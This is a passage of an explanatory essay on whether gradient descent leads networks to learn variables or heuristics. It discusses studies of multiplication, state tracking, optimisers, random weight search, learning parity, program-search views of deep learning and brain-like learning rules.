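ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from place k − 1

We write the last digit of each place's total in the answer and carry the rest to the next place. For 12 × 34, place 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Place 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. Place 2 gives 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which is 4, so the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the digit in place 3 depends on ten such products, four directly and six through the carry. The ordinary networks learned places 0, 1 and 7 early and place 2 later, but never learned places 3 to 6.

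The alternative, implicit chain-of-thought, starts with training text that includes the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these would be 48 + 360 and their sum. After every pass through the data, the researchers removed the first eight tokens of the remaining steps, until the text went straight from the problem to the answer. A model with the same two-layer architecture then got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any intermediate steps.

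Bai and colleagues found that attention heads in this network's first layer each attend to one digit from each number and store information about that pair in the residual stream. When the network predicts a digit of the answer, second-layer heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. A head's output is a weighted sum of two digit vectors, so it identifies the pair, and other parts of the network presumably have to compute the product.

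The network also arranged the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A digit's position around its pentagon gives its remainder after division by 5, which together with its parity identifies the digit. The ordinary network had no obvious arrangement of this kind.

The stored pairs are good candidates for variables, because the same heads collect them whatever the digits are. The evidence comes from attention patterns, probes and changes to the digits in the problem. Bai and colleagues didn't swap a stored pair between problems, which would have been the most direct test.

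They did test their explanation of the failure by adding a second term to the loss, which penalised errors in predicting the running total ĉₖ from two attention heads. The training text again had only problems and answers, and the two-layer network got 99 per cent right. The architecture could therefore represent a method for multiplication, and gradient descent could find it with help. But both remedies, like the extra error signals that helped Thomm and colleagues' smaller network, gave the network correct intermediate results during training. These results contain much more information about the method than the answers do, although they don't specify what each head should do.

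These failures also don't mean that transformers can't learn multiplication from answers alone. Bai and colleagues mention a model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95 per cent after fine-tuning. They treat this as a further failure, but it is far better than 1 per cent. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing the problem as a single line of tokens. When the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, long multiplication needs only steps between neighbouring cells, and the paper reports that an architecture built for this needs just 321 parameters.

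### An early heuristic that stays

Earlier training can also influence which method a model learns, even when the final task is the same. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on a task similar to a shell game. The input is a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model has to give the order of the objects after each one. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

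A model could follow the objects one rearrangement at a time, but it would need a layer for each step. Li and colleagues found no sign of models doing this. Some models used an associative method, which works because we can group the steps as we like. Doing A, B, C and D in order is the same as combining A with B, combining C with D, and then combining the results. After one layer, each position holds the combined effect of the last two steps. Each further layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. Wu and colleagues' network may have used a similar doubling to follow its chains of 13 assignments.

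Other models began with a heuristic based on parity. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the number of odd rearrangements in a sequence determines whether the final order is an even or an odd rearrangement of the original. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. The model then uses a version of the associative method to choose among the rest.

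Models with the parity heuristic learned it early, for the full length of the training sequences, and only then learned the exact order. The heuristic remained in the finished models, where attention heads in the early layers attended to the odd rearrangements. These models generally did worse on longer sequences than models that used only the associative method. Belinda Li suggests in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) that models build the heuristics they use early in training into their later mechanisms. The first-line heuristic in Wu and colleagues' network lasted in much the same way.

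The size of the model made little difference. Sometimes, changing only the order of the training examples changed the method. To see whether they could control the outcome, Li and colleagues gave the models other training first:

| Earlier training | Method learned afterwards |
|---|---|
| Predicting only whether the order was even or odd | Parity heuristic, even in pretrained Pythia models, which usually didn't use it |
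| Predicting the next symbol in documents with topics, where some symbols tended to occur together | Associative method, in all models trained from random weights |
| Predicting random symbols | No change in how often each method appeared |

The random-symbol control shows that additional training alone doesn't have this effect. So the table is good evidence that what a network learns first can determine which method it uses later, even when the architecture and final task stay the same.

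The evidence about the methods themselves is less complete. Li and colleagues inserted activations from a run on one sequence into a run on another and trained probes, but they caution that the patterns they found are necessary but not sufficient for each method. We also don't know whether the models combine rearrangements with a general operation or a stored table, because three objects give only 36 pairs of rearrangements, few enough to store.

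### The choice of optimiser

Engineers can leave the data, loss and architecture alone and still change how the network uses the gradient. Many optimisers follow the formula

new weights = old weights − learning rate × P × gradient

where P is a grid of numbers called a preconditioner. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) leaves the gradient as it is. Adam and its variant AdamW rescale each weight's step separately. Shampoo also takes account of how changing one weight affects the gradient of another.

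Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 1). SGD lowers both. If P has rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), multiplying the gradient by P gives (3.5, −1), so the optimiser lowers the first weight and raises the second. This makes sense if such a large change to the first weight would overshoot unless the second one compensated.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution they reach. They trained a small perceptron on three versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, with the pixels shuffled differently in each. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW. The Shampoo networks' activations also occupied fewer dimensions, even when all the networks started from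 the same weights.

Pascanu and colleagues think that plain gradient descent makes wasteful movements because it treats each weight independently and then has to correct itself. They think these movements spread a representation over more dimensions than it needs, which leaves less room for later tasks. They offer the experiments mainly as illustrations. Even if a representation is compact, it could be a heuristic rather than a variable.

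*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trains networks on images in which both a digit and a pixel predict the label, then tests them on images where the two cues disagree. Networks trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer. Networks trained with Muon, an optimiser that makes the update to a matrix of weights about equally large in every direction, ended up relying more on the pixel, which is a shortcut if the goal is to recognise digits. But the paper finds that neither optimiser is always better, since the properties of the data also matter.

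*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also reports systematic differences between networks trained with Muon, Adam and SGD, using the same architectures and training budgets. None of these comparisons tested for variable binding, so we can conclude only that the optimiser can change which regularities a network relies on.

### Finding weights at random

A more radical change is to stop using gradients. We can draw weights at random until a network fits the training examples, then test it on new ones. If the network generalises, gradient descent can't be the reason.

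In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found that, with very small training sets, networks found by guessing weights at random did about as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024) got more mixed results. Making networks wider improved generalisation for SGD-trained networks but not for random ones, so they attribute the improvement to SGD. Making networks deeper worsened generalisation for both SGD-trained and random networks, which they attribute to the architecture.

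A single unit shows how an architecture can favour one rule without any training. Let the unit output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) should give 0, 1 and 1. Both "or" and "exclusive-or" fit these examples, but for (1, 1) "or" gives 1 and "exclusive-or" gives 0. Fitting the examples requires b to be at or below zero and both w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be above zero. Then w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero, so every unit with random weights that fits the examples computes "or". A larger network can compute either rule, but one rule may take up far more of the space of weights than the other.

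Furman, who argues that deep learning amounts to a search for programs, agrees that the mapping from weights to functions is strongly biased towards simple functions. He informally guesses that there is a good chance this bias accounts for about 80 per cent of the explanation.

Guessing is only practical with very few examples. If a random network has an even chance of getting each of 30 yes-or-no examples right, we'd need about a billion tries to find one that gets them all right. On Wu and colleagues' programs, which have ten possible answers, it would take about ten billion tries to fit ten examples. These results show that part of the bias towards generalisation lies in the architecture, but we can't use guessing to find out whether the architecture favours variable binding.

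### Parity and the information in a gradient

Gradient descent also has great difficulty finding some simple rules. Suppose each input is a string of 20 bits, and a hidden rule selects some of them and outputs whether an odd number of the selected bits are 1. Each bit is either selected or not, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible rules, all of which are short programs. Each example that isn't redundant rules out half of the remaining rules, so 20 such examples are enough to identify the right one.

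Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ERM*, state the general result. Suppose a program of L symbols, from an alphabet of size |Σ|, computes the right answers. If we try every program in order of length and keep the first that fits m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

(L log|Σ| + log(2L²/δ)) / m

The number of examples we need depends on the length of the program, not on the size of the input. The search takes the most computation, because even a ten-symbol alphabet gives 10²⁰ programs of 20 symbols.

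Gradient descent has the opposite problem. Each step is cheap, but the gradient contains very little information about which parity rule is right. Let y be +1 for odd and −1 for even, and let g be the rate at which the network's output changes as we raise one weight. With squared error, that weight's gradient is

average of 2(output − y)g = average of 2 × output × g − average of 2yg

Only the last term depends on the right rule. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and g can't correlate strongly with many of them at once. If we square the average of yg for each of the 1,048,576 rules, the squares add up to the average of g². When g has a typical size of 1, the average of yg therefore has a typical size of 1/1,024. A batch of B random examples adds noise of about 1/√B, so a batch would need roughly a million examples for the signal to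 be as large as the noise.

Singhal and colleagues prove a lower bound for a version of SGD that changes one weight at a time and uses new examples at every step. To get an error rate at least ε below the 50 per cent of guessing, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to

2ⁿε² / B^(3/2)

where n is the number of bits. Each additional bit doubles this bound. In their experiments, a transformer trained on 100,000 examples of a rule that used ten bits fitted its training data but stayed close to chance on new inputs. This is what premise 3 of the sceptical argument predicts, and here there is a mathematical reason for it.

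The bound doesn't cover every way a network might get the answer. Singhal and colleagues also used GPT-5-Thinking, a language model, to propose programs, and checked each one against held-out examples. This recovered the exact parity rule with only 200 examples. In one run, the model tried simple heuristics before turning to a form of linear algebra that solves the problem directly. GPT-5-Thinking was itself trained by gradient descent, so a network trained that way can evidently still solve the problem by using a method it learned elsewhere.

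The bound also depends on the training signal. If every example included the running result after each bit, the problem would split into 20 easy ones, because whether bit 7 can change the result depends only on whether the rule uses it. This may be why Li and colleagues' models learned the parity of 100 rearrangements so early. Their training included the right order after every step, and every step counted, so the models didn't have to discover which steps mattered. The running totals in the multiplication study helped in a similar way.

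### Deep learning as a search for programs

Furman suggests that deep learning is a practical approximation to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. He thinks this explains why trained networks contain compositional structures such as the rotation circuit for modular addition. On his account, networks generalise because they are biased towards simple programs and because real tasks tend to have simple solutions, and neither condition would be enough alone.

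A 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits the view that training searches for simple programs. They trained the same image-recognition architecture, with the same procedure, on real labels and on random ones. The networks fitted both sets of labels, but only the one trained on real labels generalised. Such a search would produce this result, because random labels have no short explanation and the network has to store them. But a procedure that learns broad heuristics where it can and stores answers otherwise would produce it too, so the experiment doesn't establish that the network found a program with variables.

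Parity complicates the comparison between gradient descent and an ideal search, because the ideal search finds the right rule quickly and gradient descent doesn't. Furman accepts this and adds the example of pseudorandom functions. Short programs can produce these functions, but no efficient learner could identify them without breaking standard assumptions in cryptography. He concludes that gradient descent must prefer different programs than the ideal search does.

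His explanation is that gradient descent works only with the network's current implementation and others close to it. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and we want the output to be twice the input. With weights (1, 1) or (2, 0.5), the network computes the same function, returning its input unchanged, so the loss is the same. But for an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent takes (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.2), which gives an output of 1.44, and (2, 0.5) to (2.1, 0.9), which gives 1.89.

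For this reason, Furman distinguishes between the weights, the effective program they implement, and the function that program computes. A short program for the right function may exist but be far from the network's current program. What a network has already learned therefore affects what it can learn next, as it did for the models with the parity heuristic. An ideal search does not depend on earlier learning in this way. Furman admits that nobody has precisely defined an effective program, which makes his hypothesis difficult to test at present.

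If he is right, gradient descent can find variables, but mostly when partial versions of the mechanism already reduce the loss. This is a better claim for the sceptic than "gradient descent yields only heuristics". It also fits Exoo and colleagues' network, which learned to add before it learned to bind.

### How the brain's learning differs

People evidently learn many general rules, and their brains probably don't use standard backpropagation. In the equations above, the change in W₁ depends on errors at the output, which return through W₂ᵀ, the same weights that carried the signal forward. Synapses mostly transmit in one direction, so the brain would need a separate return path, and researchers don't know how it would keep that path matched to the forward one. The Hebbian term avoids this problem because it uses only the activity of the two units and the weight between them. Many studies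 have found that synapses change in roughly this way.

But a Hebbian rule alone doesn't correct errors, so the brain probably needs something else as well. Contrastive Hebbian learning and predictive coding are two candidates, though Cao and colleagues' versions of both use W₂ᵀ for feedback and so still need matching connections.

Cao and colleagues compared their learning rules with three findings about children. Children generally learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, their knowledge sometimes reorganises abruptly, and they may believe things they have never observed, such as that worms have bones. Gradient descent, contrastive Hebbian learning, and rules with moderate amounts of inhibitory feedback or Hebbian learning reproduced all three findings, but very strong Hebbian learning did not. The findings therefore rule out some rules but don't show which one the brain uses, and they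 give no reason to think its effects must be very different from those of gradient descent.

If the brain learns variables, the reason could be how it learns, but it also differs from artificial networks in its architecture, its experience and what evolution provides before learning starts, and any of these could be responsible. Cao and colleagues' experiment can't help here because it had no task that required binding. A better test would be to train the same transformer on Wu and colleagues' programs with several learning rules, including some that neurons could plausibly carry out, and then swap values inside each network. If the more brain-like rules produced cleaner swaps at the same accuracy, we would have some evidence that the brain's way of learning favours variables.
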